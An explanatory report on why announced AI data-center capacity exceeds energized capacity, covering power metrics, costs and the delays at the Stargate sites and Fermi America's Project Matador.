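# The gap between announced and delivered AI data-center capacity

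## What a gigawatt figure measures, and the steps from announcement to running chips

AI data centers are buildings full of specialized chips for training and running AI systems. Companies usually state their size in gigawatts (GW) of electric power, because the power supply largely determines where a site can go and how much computing it can hold. One gigawatt, or a thousand megawatts (MW), is about what a million American homes draw. Companies and governments have announced far more capacity than anyone has built and connected. *Announced capacity* is the power that a developer, company or government says a site will have, whatever stage the site has reached. *Energized capacity* is the power that a site can already draw to run computers.

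Planned capacity far exceeds operating capacity where the industry is busiest. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), an engineering review from Aalborg University in Denmark, lists 11.3 GW operating in Virginia against 37.5 GW planned, and 1.8 GW against 10 GW in Dallas, counting data centers of every kind. Large sites take years to build, and a campus announced last spring should still be unfinished, so the gap does not by itself show that anyone has failed or exaggerated. Judging a particular case requires some knowledge of how long each stage normally lasts and what the gigawatts count, since a developer, a utility and a cloud company can give three different but correct numbers for one site.

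### From announcement to running chips

A typical project needs land, a request to connect to the grid, a grid study, a connection agreement, permits, financing, equipment orders, construction, energization (switching on the power supply), chip installation and finally a customer who uses the chips. Developers work on several of these steps at once, so the order varies. They can announce a project at any point, even before they have the land.

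Securing land has no typical timetable. The developer needs a large site with power and water nearby, and neighbours who will accept it. Song and colleagues note that friction with residents has led developers to abandon projects. They cite Michigan, where Detroit's city council passed a resolution in 2026 against unrestricted water use by data centers, and a nearby utility authority suspended one data center's water supply for 12 months.

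The developer then files an *interconnection request*, an application to the utility or grid operator to connect a site of a stated size. The application joins the *large-load queue*, the list of pending requests from very large electricity users. Engineers study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the new load. They normally start from what the equipment can carry without overheating, subtract what the operator has already promised to others, and compare the remainder with the site's demand at the annual peak. This method doesn't account for a data center's willingness to cut its use at that hour. One analysis that Song and colleagues cite found room for 76 GW of new load in the United States, about a tenth of the country's peak demand, if the new users accepted curtailment of 0.25%. If there is too little room, the site has to wait for new lines and transformers. The parties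 sign a connection agreement once engineers find enough room or the parties settle who will build and pay for the upgrades.

Most of the waiting happens at the grid connection. Song and colleagues estimate that building a data center takes 18 to 36 months, while the work on the grid side takes 5 to 10 years. They give lead times from planning to connection of 10 years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, 7 in Virginia, 5 in Atlanta, 2.5 in Dallas and 2 in Mumbai. When their review appeared, grid operators in Alberta, Denmark and the Netherlands had paused new applications. Elsewhere, operators have been replacing the first come, first served rule, which rewarded developers for applying early, with rules that prioritize the projects that are most ready.

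Permit timing also varies because it depends on local authorities. Projects usually need permits for building, water and air quality. Nearly every site needs an air permit, since even data centers on the grid keep diesel generators for emergencies. A site that burns gas for its main supply needs an air permit for that as well. A refusal can end the project or force a redesign.

Financing tends to depend on an *anchor tenant*, the main customer, whose signed contract lets a developer raise money for the site. Without one, a project may stall even if the developer has land and permits. The developer orders equipment after raising the money, or sometimes before. Average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Song and colleagues. The wait for gas turbines is worse. *OpenAI's Stargate Data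 Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks such projects, describes a seven-year wait for combined-cycle turbines, the efficient kind that large power stations use. The developer Crusoe instead bought turbines of a type first made for passenger aircraft, and the lead times for those then grew as well.

Construction is comparatively quick. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*, Crusoe got the first 200 MW running at Abilene, Texas, 15 months after starting work. The best survey of gigawatt-scale construction comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company documents. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of capacity. That range is based partly on forecasts, because several of the sites had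 not yet reached 1 GW. Delays at this stage are usually due to shortages of labour and materials.

Energization requires the operator to test the connection and the data center to meet the grid's technical rules. These rules can limit how fast the data center changes its draw, to 10 MW a minute in Alberta and up to 60 MW a minute in Denmark. A failed test delays energization, as does a late transformer or substation, which can leave a finished building without power.

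Installing the chips takes several more months. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to cover the interior work, the racks and the network, and it postpones its estimate if no cooling or power equipment has appeared by then. A data center doesn't earn money as soon as its racks have power. In Constellation Research's *Nebius' Q2 revenue boom*, an executive of the cloud company Nebius says the remaining steps are commissioning the data center, building the network and the clusters, deploying the software platform and bringing in the customers. Some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power, others when its first computing clusters come online.

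Because the steps overlap, the slowest one sets the date, and in much of the world that is the grid connection. This makes *on-site generation* appealing, since power plants or fuel cells at the data center itself can replace the grid connection or power the site until it is ready. Developers still have to wait for generating equipment, as the turbine orders show, but that wait has often been shorter.

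### One campus, several gigawatt figures

A data center's power can be measured at four levels, each of which includes the one before. *Chip power* covers the AI chips alone. *Server power* adds the ordinary processors, memory and other hardware in the same machines. *IT power* is the power available to all the servers, storage and the network between them. *Facility power* adds cooling, lighting, electrical losses and everything else on the site. For one widely used Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72, Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies chip power by 1.74 to get total IT power, so the chips account for a little over half of it.

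The standard measure of the outermost layer is *power usage effectiveness*, or PUE:

PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

A PUE of 1 would mean that every watt reached the computers. The ratio has two versions, and confusing them causes errors. Ordinary PUE compares energy used over a period, often a year, while peak PUE compares capacities. Peak PUE is usually somewhat higher because cooling must be sized for the hottest afternoon. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better evidence about a site. Yearly averages can be much lower. Google's was 1.09 in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* cites a 2023 American average of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities, compared with 1.43 for data centers in general.

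A campus in Shackelford County, Texas, shows what the conversion does. Vantage Data Centers, its developer, announced it in August 2025 under the name Frontier. Oracle is to own the chips and OpenAI to use them. Vantage described a 1.4 GW campus and, elsewhere in the same announcement, 1.4 GW "of GPU compute capacity". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) takes the figure as IT power and estimates the facility power at about 2 GW, which implies a PUE of about 1.43:

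1.4 GW × 1.43 ≈ 2 GW

Epoch AI attributes the high ratio to the Texan summer and a closed-loop cooling system, which saves water but uses more electricity. The estimate for the same campus would fall to about 1.7 GW with the hyperscaler default of 1.2, and to 1.5 GW with Google's yearly average.

Then there is the question of how much of the campus a figure covers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* breaks it into ten buildings of 140 MW of IT power each. Epoch AI expects them to start up one after another, so the first phase is a tenth of the final build-out. A reporter with a deadline could fairly pick any of these:

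| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 GW | Energized capacity in July 2026 | Epoch AI |
| 0.14 GW | IT power of the first building | Epoch AI |
| 1.4 GW | IT power of all ten buildings | Vantage Data Centers |
| About 2 GW | Facility power of all ten buildings | Epoch AI |
| 2.58 GW | Gross capacity of the on-site gas engines | Cleanview |

The largest number is the generating capacity in an application for a state air permit, which covers up to 620 gas engines. It exceeds the facility power by more than a quarter, presumably because a campus without a grid connection needs spare engines to run while others are being repaired. Generating capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a site will do.

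The power a developer has requested from a utility is a separate figure. The developer of the Shackelford campus may not have requested any, since Cleanview found no public plans to connect the campus to the grid, so a count of data centers based only on utility queues could miss it. More often, such counts overstate capacity because developers request more power than they will ever use.

Announced dates can be as ambiguous as gigawatt figures. Vantage promised "delivery" of the first building in the second half of 2026, which Epoch AI notes means handing the completed building to the tenant. Epoch AI adds six months to listed construction dates for commissioning and installation before it counts a building as fully operational.

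### Dollars per gigawatt

Cost estimates depend just as much on which power figure is used. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated the typical capital cost of an AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of *server* power, of which $30 billion was for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The same data center cost about $30 billion per gigawatt of *facility* power. Multiplying a site's facility power by the $44 billion figure therefore overstates its cost by nearly half.

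In the current Epoch AI model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. This is lower than the older estimate almost entirely because the unit changed from server power to IT power. Epoch AI estimates that IT power is 1.14 times server power, and dividing the older estimate by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, split into $26.3 billion and $12.3 billion. Dividing either figure by a typical PUE of 1.3 gives about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

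A company's announced budget may leave out most of the cost of a data center. Vantage announced an investment of over $25 billion at Shackelford, or about $18 billion per gigawatt of IT power, while Epoch AI projects that the campus will cost $53 billion with its chips. Vantage did not itemise its figure, but developers do not normally buy their tenants' computers, and the computers at Shackelford belong to Oracle. Anyone estimating gigawatts from an investment pledge therefore needs to know whether it includes chips. By Epoch AI's current estimates, $100 billion would pay for about 2.6 GW of IT power with chips included, or more than 8 GW of empty buildings.

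### Contracted and active power

Cloud companies also report two company-wide figures. *Contracted power* is what the company has signed for, and *active power* is the part of it that is running. CoreWeave is a *neocloud*, a newer type of company that rents out AI chips. It had more than 4.6 GW contracted and more than 1.7 GW active after the third quarter of 2026, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, from the newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026). A headline that used the contracted figure could lead readers to think CoreWeave has nearly three times as much power running as it does.

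The gap is not necessarily a sign of trouble. A year earlier, CoreWeave had about 590 MW active out of 2.9 GW contracted (CoreWeave, 2025), so the active share has risen from a fifth to more than a third, and active power has almost tripled. In the latest quarter, however, CoreWeave signed for over 900 MW and switched on about 200 MW. It also raised its outlook for revenue, profit and capital spending but left its year-end target for active power unchanged at over 1.85 GW. The gap matters to a company that borrows heavily because customers start paying for most capacity only once it works, although some of CoreWeave's customers now pay large sums in advance.

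Companies differ in what they must hold before they call power "contracted". At Nebius, the term covers sites with land and power commitments, not computing capacity in operation, as The Energy Mag explains. In August 2026, Nebius was aiming for 5 GW of contracted power and 0.8 to 1 GW of *connected* power by the end of the year. Constellation Research reports that the company expected almost all of the contracted power to come online over the following three to three and a half years. Connected power is a third category, slightly broader than active power, because a connected site may still lack its network and chips.

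### Peak load, average load and computing capacity

All the site figures so far describe capacity, the most that a site can draw at one moment. Actual consumption is lower. In late November 2026 Epoch AI was following 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. It estimated that their average draw was typically 60 to 80% of capacity, or about 12 to 16 GW, because of idle time and maintenance. Grid planners care about the peak because the lines have to carry it, while statistics on electricity use record the average. At 70% of capacity, the finished Shackelford campus would draw 1.4 GW on average. This matches its IT power only by coincidence, but such matches make it easy to confuse the two figures.

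Gigawatts convert only loosely into computing capacity, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt, and newer ones generally do more. Analysts therefore often express a site's capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would match its performance. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI training, and divides by the H100's rate of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The result is a theoretical maximum that does not account for how well the chips work together or how busy their owner keeps them.

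The AI data center with the most power doesn't always have the most computing capacity. In Epoch AI's November list, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most IT power, at 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946 MW but ranked first in computing capacity, with about 1.11 million H100-equivalents to New Carlisle's 0.82 million. Colossus 2 therefore has roughly one and a half times as much computing capacity per gigawatt. Amazon fills its sites with chips it designs, while SpaceXAI relies mainly on Nvidia's.

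The ratio of computing capacity to power can vary within a single campus. Epoch AI projects that each of the first five buildings at Shackelford will hold about 308,000 H100-equivalents and each of the last five about 415,000, with the same 140 MW per building, because the later buildings will get newer chips. Epoch AI also lowered its projection for the finished campus from 4.2 million H100-equivalents in April 2026 to 3.6 million in July, while its figure for IT power stayed at 1.4 GW.

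## Stargate's US sites: what was promised and what is running

The Shackelford campus belongs to Stargate, the best-known of the announced AI data-center programmes. OpenAI launched Stargate at the White House in January 2025 with the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, and the partners pledged $500 billion. Stargate is a name for a group of campuses that several developers are building to house chips for OpenAI's use. News reports often confuse the money pledged, the capacity planned and the capacity running. In late 2026 the US plans totalled over 9 GW of facility power, of which probably about 1.2 GW was running, all of it in Abilene, Texas.

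### What the $500 billion was meant to buy

The original commitment was for $500 billion and 10 GW, according to Harlow in *OpenAI Plans to Build Data Center Near Ann Arbor*. The partners named most of the sites later, in batches. In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to invest more than $300 billion in 4.5 GW of new capacity, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. Five more sites followed in September, and Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* put the new totals at nearly 7 GW planned and over $400 billion. A Michigan campus then raised the totals to more than 8 GW and more than $450 billion, which OpenAI planned to invest over three years. The capacity running that autumn was 103 MW of IT power, all in one building at Abilene.

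The $500 billion pledge exceeds the estimated cost of the promised 10 GW. At Epoch AI's current cost estimates, 10 GW would cost $300 billion to $380 billion with chips included, depending on whether the partners meant facility power or IT power. Epoch AI notes that the figures for the sites mix the two. Its projected costs for the six largest sites total only about $255 billion. The rest of the pledge might cover financing, power plants or replacement chips, or $500 billion might have been chosen as a round number for the White House announcement. Either way, the pledge is a poor basis for estimating capacity. Abilene, the part that exists, accounts for an estimated $31.2 billion, or 6% of the pledge.

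### The seven sites

In April 2026 Epoch AI counted seven US Stargate sites with over 9 GW planned and 0.6 GW running, both in facility power. Five days later it lowered the running figure to about 0.3 GW, as its *Changelog* records. It had counted four buildings at Abilene as running, but a post by Oracle put the operational capacity there at 200 MW, enough for only two. The other two had looked complete from above since March but weren't yet fully in operation.

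The table compares the April plans with Epoch AI's latest estimates. These estimates are in IT power, so they are lower than the April figures even where the plans haven't changed.

| Site | Planned, April 2026 (facility power) | Planned, latest (IT power) | Running, latest (IT power) | State of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 824 MW | 824 MW (estimate, November) | All eight buildings probably running |
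| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | 1,400 MW | 0 (July) | First building likely to start in August 2027 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | 1,750 MW | 0 (July) | Structural work under way, no gas supply |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | 857 MW | 0 (July) | Roofing of first building under way in March |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 902 MW | 0 (mid-2026) | Two buildings about half roofed |
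| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | 988 MW | 0 (May) | Groundwork for first building |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | No estimate | 0 (April) | Some cleared land |

The first six sites have a combined planned IT power of 6.7 GW, about 12% of which is running. Epoch AI expects five of them to be finished in the fourth quarter of 2028, but the dates match partly because of how it estimates them. For Milam County, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* starts from the median time other sites took to get from land clearing to 1 GW, which is 2 to 2.5 years. That gives a date at the beginning of 2028, and Epoch AI then adds a year because delays are more likely than early finishes.

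The evidence for Shackelford is better because a state register lists a completion date for each building. The first building's date is 15 February 2027, at least six weeks later than Vantage had promised (late 2026). Epoch AI expects the last building to start up in November 2028.

OpenAI had said that Milam County and Lordstown could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027. Of the sites at zero in the table, Milam may be the first to start running, since regulatory filings gave October 2026 as the delivery date for its first building. The Lordstown site is mainly an AI server factory that SoftBank runs with the manufacturer Foxconn. Epoch AI saw no large data center under construction there, and Lordstown has banned future ones.

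The two big campuses that will rely on the grid started later. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* projects 902 MW at Port Washington by the end of 2028. Epoch AI saw two half-roofed buildings there and half a foundation for a third. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* projects 988 MW in Saline Township by the same date, but Epoch AI could make out only groundwork at the site.

### Abilene, and the 900 MW that changed hands

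Abilene has eight buildings, each with 103 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to May 2024, the start-up of the first building to September 2025 and that of the second to December. Buildings 3 and 4 followed in May 2026. On 10 September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings to the customer, with 618 MW, or 75% of the total. It gave no date for the last two, but Epoch AI estimates that they started up around 1 November. Epoch AI's April report had put completion in the third quarter of 2026, so on that estimate the last two buildings missed the date.

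The November date is a slightly shaky inference. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI allowed it the same seven months it thought Building 3 had needed. But Epoch AI's timeline now puts Building 3's start-up in late May, which makes the interval eight months and would put Building 8 in late November. Either way, the delay is a month or two, on a campus that went from land clearing to about 1.2 GW of facility power in two and a half years. Abilene now ranks third by IT power among the AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks and has about a twentieth of their combined total.

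OpenAI had wanted more there. It planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW, but by April 2026 it had dropped the extra 900 MW and decided to direct that capacity to other locations. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe, the developer, to take the adjacent 900 MW site:

1.2 GW (OpenAI) + 0.9 GW (Microsoft) = 2.1 GW

OpenAI's withdrawal did not reduce the national total of announced capacity, because the developer still planned to build the 900 MW, with Microsoft as the customer instead. The cancellation does lower forecasts of OpenAI's own computing capacity, unless OpenAI replaces the 900 MW elsewhere. If it does, the national total could rise by 900 MW, because Microsoft and OpenAI would each have a site. Microsoft's share is also still only planned and has to go through the same stages as any other project.

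### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, the largest of the seven sites, is also the one in the most trouble. STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing the campus of four large buildings near Santa Teresa, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. According to Cleanview, Oracle has an 18-year lease and OpenAI is to use the chips. Cleanview found no public plans to connect the campus to the grid, so the data center can't operate until its on-site generation is running.

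Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 1,750 MW of IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, the whole site would draw 2.45 GW, exactly the maximum capacity of the planned power plant. The projection may be a little high if some of that capacity is spare.

**Turbine permits.** Most of what is known about what went wrong comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data-center forecasts to investors. According to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, the first plan was for two gas-fired power plants, East and West, each with its own state air permit. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year is classed as a major source of pollution and faces stricter rules. The applicant asked for a cap of 248.90 tons for East and 249.97 tons for West. In December 2025 the New Mexico Environment Department found that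 East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and that it couldn't enforce caps so close to the threshold. If the state had treated them as one plant, even the requested caps would have added up to almost 499 tons, about twice the threshold.

In March 2026 the department postponed its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing. It cited about 7,155 comments and the applicant's plan to amend the filings. The equipment was also uncertain, since the application for West listed 34 turbines of two types, "depending on availability for purchase". By then the plants could no longer meet the published schedule, which had them operating in the fourth quarter of 2026.

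**Fuel cells.** On 27 April Oracle withdrew both applications and filed for fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead. Fuel cells get electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, and the expected nitrogen oxides fell to about 37 tons a year. But the fuel cells still need natural gas, and the plan called for 400,000 dekatherms a day. A dekatherm holds 1.055 gigajoules of energy, so the flow works out as:

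400,000 × 1.055 GJ ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.9 GW

Fuel cells that turn half of this energy into electricity would produce about 2.45 GW. The pipeline is therefore the right size to power the whole campus at full load.

**The pipeline.** The gas was to come through the Green Chile Pipeline, a line of about 18 miles that the pipeline company Transwestern plans to build. Under a September 2025 contract, the line was to enter service on 15 August 2026. In January 2026 Transwestern applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for fast-track approval, which is available only if no objection stands. On 20 March the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the line cross state trust land. On 13 April FERC staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. Transwestern had 30 days to fix this but did not, and on 15 May FERC opened a full review and demanded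 an analysis of routes that avoid state land. Such reviews take 18 to 24 months, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), a Russian summary of later work by SemiAnalysis. That would put the decision between November 2027 and May 2028.

The ways around the review all failed. FERC asked in June whether an exemption for pipelines within a single state might apply, and Transwestern conceded that it didn't. A landowner refused permission for one route around the state land. The State Land Office turned the project down again in mid-July. *Oracle отложила строительство газопровода для крупнейшего дата-центра стоимостью $165 миллиардов* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that the land commissioner's reasons were that the line would benefit investors and developers but do little for state land, strain natural resources and raise emissions.

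The only remaining option was trucks. ServerNews reports that they could supply 100 to 200 MW at best, because every 100 MW takes about 55 tankers a day. The full campus would need about 1,350 tankers a day, or nearly one a minute.

In May Oracle warned FERC that a delay could endanger the project's wider goals. On 10 June, less than four weeks after the full review began, it told investors to expect customer delivery in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis concluded that neither the federal filings nor normal construction times supported that date. They moved their estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029.

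Most of the news from August to October was bad for Oracle. In August, Transwestern delayed the pipeline's start to 1 February 2027 (Stan, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, 2026). In September, Oracle sent a *force majeure* notice to the developer, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl, citing delays in securing power (BNN Bloomberg, *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays*, 2026). Such a notice invokes a contract clause for events outside a party's control.

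Oracle has good reason to want relief from rent on the New Mexico site. Mark (2026), in *$ORCL's New Mexico Data Center Lease has "Hell-or-High-Water" Terms*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Oracle can't terminate the lease and must pay rent even if the site has no power. Oracle replied that its force majeure notice was not an exit and that both sides remained aligned. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* describes the notice as a request for protection from rent if delays affect a planned launch in 2028. If "launch" means the first delivery, Oracle's date had moved by at least six months since June.

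*Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 8 October that Oracle might truck in compressed gas. Oracle has done this for more than a year at a site near Salt Lake City, at four times the price of pipeline gas. A week after the report, Oracle and its partner Yucca Growth Infrastructure proposed a new fuel-cell design that would cut permitted emissions by about 35%. The press release *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* (WebWire) presents the change as a response to the state's technical questions and to public comments. So a year after construction began, the state was still reviewing both the power plant and the route for its fuel.

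SemiAnalysis's date of 2029 is more believable for most of the campus. The new pipeline date of February 2027 depends on a right of way that the state has refused twice and a federal approval that would normally not come until at least the following November. If FERC approves the line on schedule and the state grants the right of way, gas might arrive during 2028, so 2029 is somewhat cautious. Oracle could still hand over a first part in 2027 using trucked gas, but 200 MW would be only 8% of the planned supply. Epoch AI's estimate that the whole campus will be complete at the end of 2028 looks too early, because it is based on the end date in a stormwater permit plus a year's margin, not on when the gas will arrive.

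### Georgia, and OpenAI's expectations for 2027

Some of OpenAI's plans lie outside the seven sites. One is a $20 billion data center near the coast of Georgia, which would use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta. Georgia Power, the state's largest electricity provider, had a 25-year contract to supply it from 14 August 2026. *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, 2026) reports that on 13 August the utility postponed the start, after state regulators signalled that they would object to the terms. This voluntary delay moved the deadline for approval by 12 days, to 26 August, whereas a formal objection would have brought a 30-day delay. The regulators' objections to the contract could matter much more to the project than the 12-day delay, since the site depends on the utility for its power.

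The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2026 that OpenAI was discussing lower expectations for its capacity in 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) links the discussion to that month's midterm elections, in which candidates who favour restrictions on data centers did well. OpenAI responded on 5 November, two days after the vote, with a set of new policies (ABC News, *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections*, 2026). The policies include promises that OpenAI will pay for its own power and post financial guarantees, according to Gioino's *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* (2026).

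The next day OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the American expansion would go ahead. She said the company would "keep building out those relationships with communities" to get the computing power it needs (Coglianese, 2026, *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*).

Friar's answer is compatible with the Journal's report. OpenAI can go ahead with every site and still expect less capacity next year, because capacity in 2027 depends mostly on buildings already under construction. The only Stargate buildings that Epoch AI expects to start running in 2027 are the first three at Shackelford, which would add 420 MW of IT power, none of it before August. Milam County may add some more, and OpenAI also rents computing from other cloud companies, so its total for the year could be much higher.

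Money could also become a limit. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, relays a Wall Street Journal report from early December that OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. This presumably includes much of Stargate, so adding the two figures would double-count. OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year in late November, about the same as two months earlier and, according to one of the Journal's sources, some 20% below the company's forecast for the quarter. OpenAI replied that it is still early in realizing the technology's economic potential and that its advertising business is growing fast. It also had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for about a sixth of those commitments.

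## Project Matador, and what is gained by announcing early

Fermi America announced Project Matador, a campus near Amarillo in the Texas Panhandle, without a customer. Stargate's campuses had a user from the start, because OpenAI launched that program to meet its own needs. Fermi plans to generate most of its own power and to lease sites and buildings to companies that run AI. It has since lost one prospective tenant and one that had signed a lease, and it announced a third in November 2026, but no data center is running at the campus.

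### 17 GW and no tenant

Entrepreneur Toby Neugebauer and Rick Perry, a former Texas governor and US energy secretary, announced Project Matador in June 2025. They promised a gigawatt of power by the end of 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Fermi America, Hyundai E&C team up for Texan reactors*. The Texas Tech University System leases them about 7,570 acres next to the Pantex nuclear weapons plant. Cleanview's *Fermi America (Project Matador)* records that Fermi raised its plan from 11 GW to 17 GW after securing more air permits. That is almost as much as the combined facility power of all the AI data centers that Epoch AI was tracking in late November 2026.

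Fermi listed its shares in October 2025, nine months after its founding. It raised about $746 million at a valuation of nearly $20 billion, with no revenue, no tenants and no experience running data centers. It told investors to expect the first million square feet of buildings by April 2026 and $1.5 billion of revenue for every gigawatt built.

Cleanview's list of power sources from spring 2026 gives an idea of how much stood behind the 17 GW:

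| Source | Capacity | Status in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven mobile GE gas turbines | 157.5 MW | Leased |
| Three refurbished GE gas turbines and a steam turbine | Over 200 MW | Secured |
| Six Siemens gas turbines and a steam turbine | 478 MW rated, a little over 400 MW at the site's altitude | Bought |
| Three larger Siemens gas turbines | Up to 1.1 GW | Letter of intent |
| Grid supply | 200 MW, starting at 86 MW | Contracted |
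| Four Westinghouse nuclear reactors | 4.5 GW | Contracted, with years of licensing ahead |

These sources total about 6.6 GW, and reactors account for more than two thirds of that. Most of the gas capacity came from the three turbines covered only by a letter of intent. Fermi also planned solar power and batteries, but the 17 GW was closer to a description of what the land might eventually support than to a construction plan.

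### The first tenant withdraws

On 6 November 2025, Fermi (2025) announced that its first prospective client had agreed to advance $150 million for construction. The agreement was not a lease, and Bisnow's *Rick Perry's Fermi Loses $150M In Construction Funding From Prospective Tenant* explains that Fermi planned to start putting up buildings by the end of the year only if it could sign one. Neugebauer told an analyst that month that the negotiations were just three weeks behind schedule. The client's exclusive right to negotiate expired on 9 December, and the client terminated the funding agreement two days later, before Fermi had drawn any of the money.

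The shares fell 34%. In January 2026 investors filed a class action alleging that Fermi had overstated demand and failed to disclose how much depended on one tenant. Business Insider had named Amazon as the client, and according to Cleanview its source was Neugebauer. Christy reported for Reuters that Fermi and Neugebauer "categorically" denied the claim. The Business Insider report described the talks as still constructive.

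Construction stalled without a tenant. Fermi paused work while it waited for a state air permit, which it received on 25 February 2026, but Cleanview found that satellite images from April looked essentially the same as those from February, with cleared land and no data-center buildings. By comparison, Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, completed the shell of its first building six months after breaking ground. On 30 March, Fermi's finance chief, Miles Everson, told investors that the company would not put significant capital into construction until it had a tenant. He said it might also have to surrender turbines to preserve cash, which Neugebauer strongly opposed.

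Both men left their posts in April, when the company's market value had fallen to about $3.4 billion. The board said it had dismissed Neugebauer for serious misconduct. Ma and Malik (2026) report in *Nuclear AI Startup Fermi Promised Land and Ample Power* that he sued for wrongful termination. Neugebauer remained the largest shareholder, and Blum (2026) reports in *Feud between AI power startup Fermi and its fired CEO* that he and the new leadership fought over a proposed sale of the company. In *Bringing a Nuke to a Data Center Proxy Fight*, proxypro credits Neugebauer with assembling permits, land rights, pipeline access and turbines in record time. These are most of what a data center needs, but he had no tenant.

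### Firmer contracts, and what is on the site

In May 2026 Fermi promised to hire a chief executive and sign a binding tenant agreement within 90 days, as Bloomberg Government's *Fermi Plans to Hire New CEO and Secure Tenant Within 90 Days* (2026) records. In August it announced both. The tenant was TensorWave, a neocloud that uses chips made by AMD. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease*, from the tenant's law firm, gives the first phase as 222 MW of facility power and the term as 15 years. The rent works out as:

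$6.5 billion ÷ 15 years ÷ 0.222 GW ≈ $2 billion per gigawatt per year

This compares well with the $1.5 billion per gigawatt that Fermi had promised investors, if that was also a yearly figure. TensorWave's credit was probably the weak point, since anyone lending against a 15-year lease has to believe the tenant can pay for 15 years. In October AMD agreed to provide credit support for the 222 MW phase, and Fermi described the agreement as a key step towards project financing.

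Fermi also signed a framework agreement with Hillcore for a power complex of about 2.6 GW (Pattanaik, 2026, *Hillcore to build 2.6GW power complex at Fermi Matador site in US*). Hillcore would build, own and run the plants and later transfer them, and Fermi would put up no capital. Fermi (2026) put its total "power to market" at 4.8 GW over about 30 months, or by early 2029. When it gave that figure, it had leased out 222 MW, less than 5% of the total.

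Fermi (2026) reported in August that it had received three F-series turbines, presumably the large Siemens machines covered by the letter of intent, and had raised more than $431 million.

The feud continued at the annual meeting on 30 October, where Perry lost his re-election to the board. A company spokesperson told Goldenstein (2026), in *Rick Perry loses reelection to board of Fermi*, that Perry can stay until shareholders elect a successor and remains eligible for the seat. Neugebauer (2026), in *Fermi's Co-Founder and Largest Shareholder, Toby Neugebauer*, called the vote a rejection of Perry and the board. He also argued that voters' dislike of data centers on their grid should have helped a company that planned to supply its own power.

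On 12 November Fermi announced agreements for 600 MW with an investment-grade hyperscaler it did not name. According to *Fermi America*, an entry in Baxtel's data-center directory, the customer is to prepay $200 million and commit $15 million to early construction. Fermi terminated the TensorWave lease, which had never taken effect. Amazon is an obvious guess for the new customer given the Business Insider story, but Fermi denied that earlier connection, and the customer's identity remains unconfirmed.

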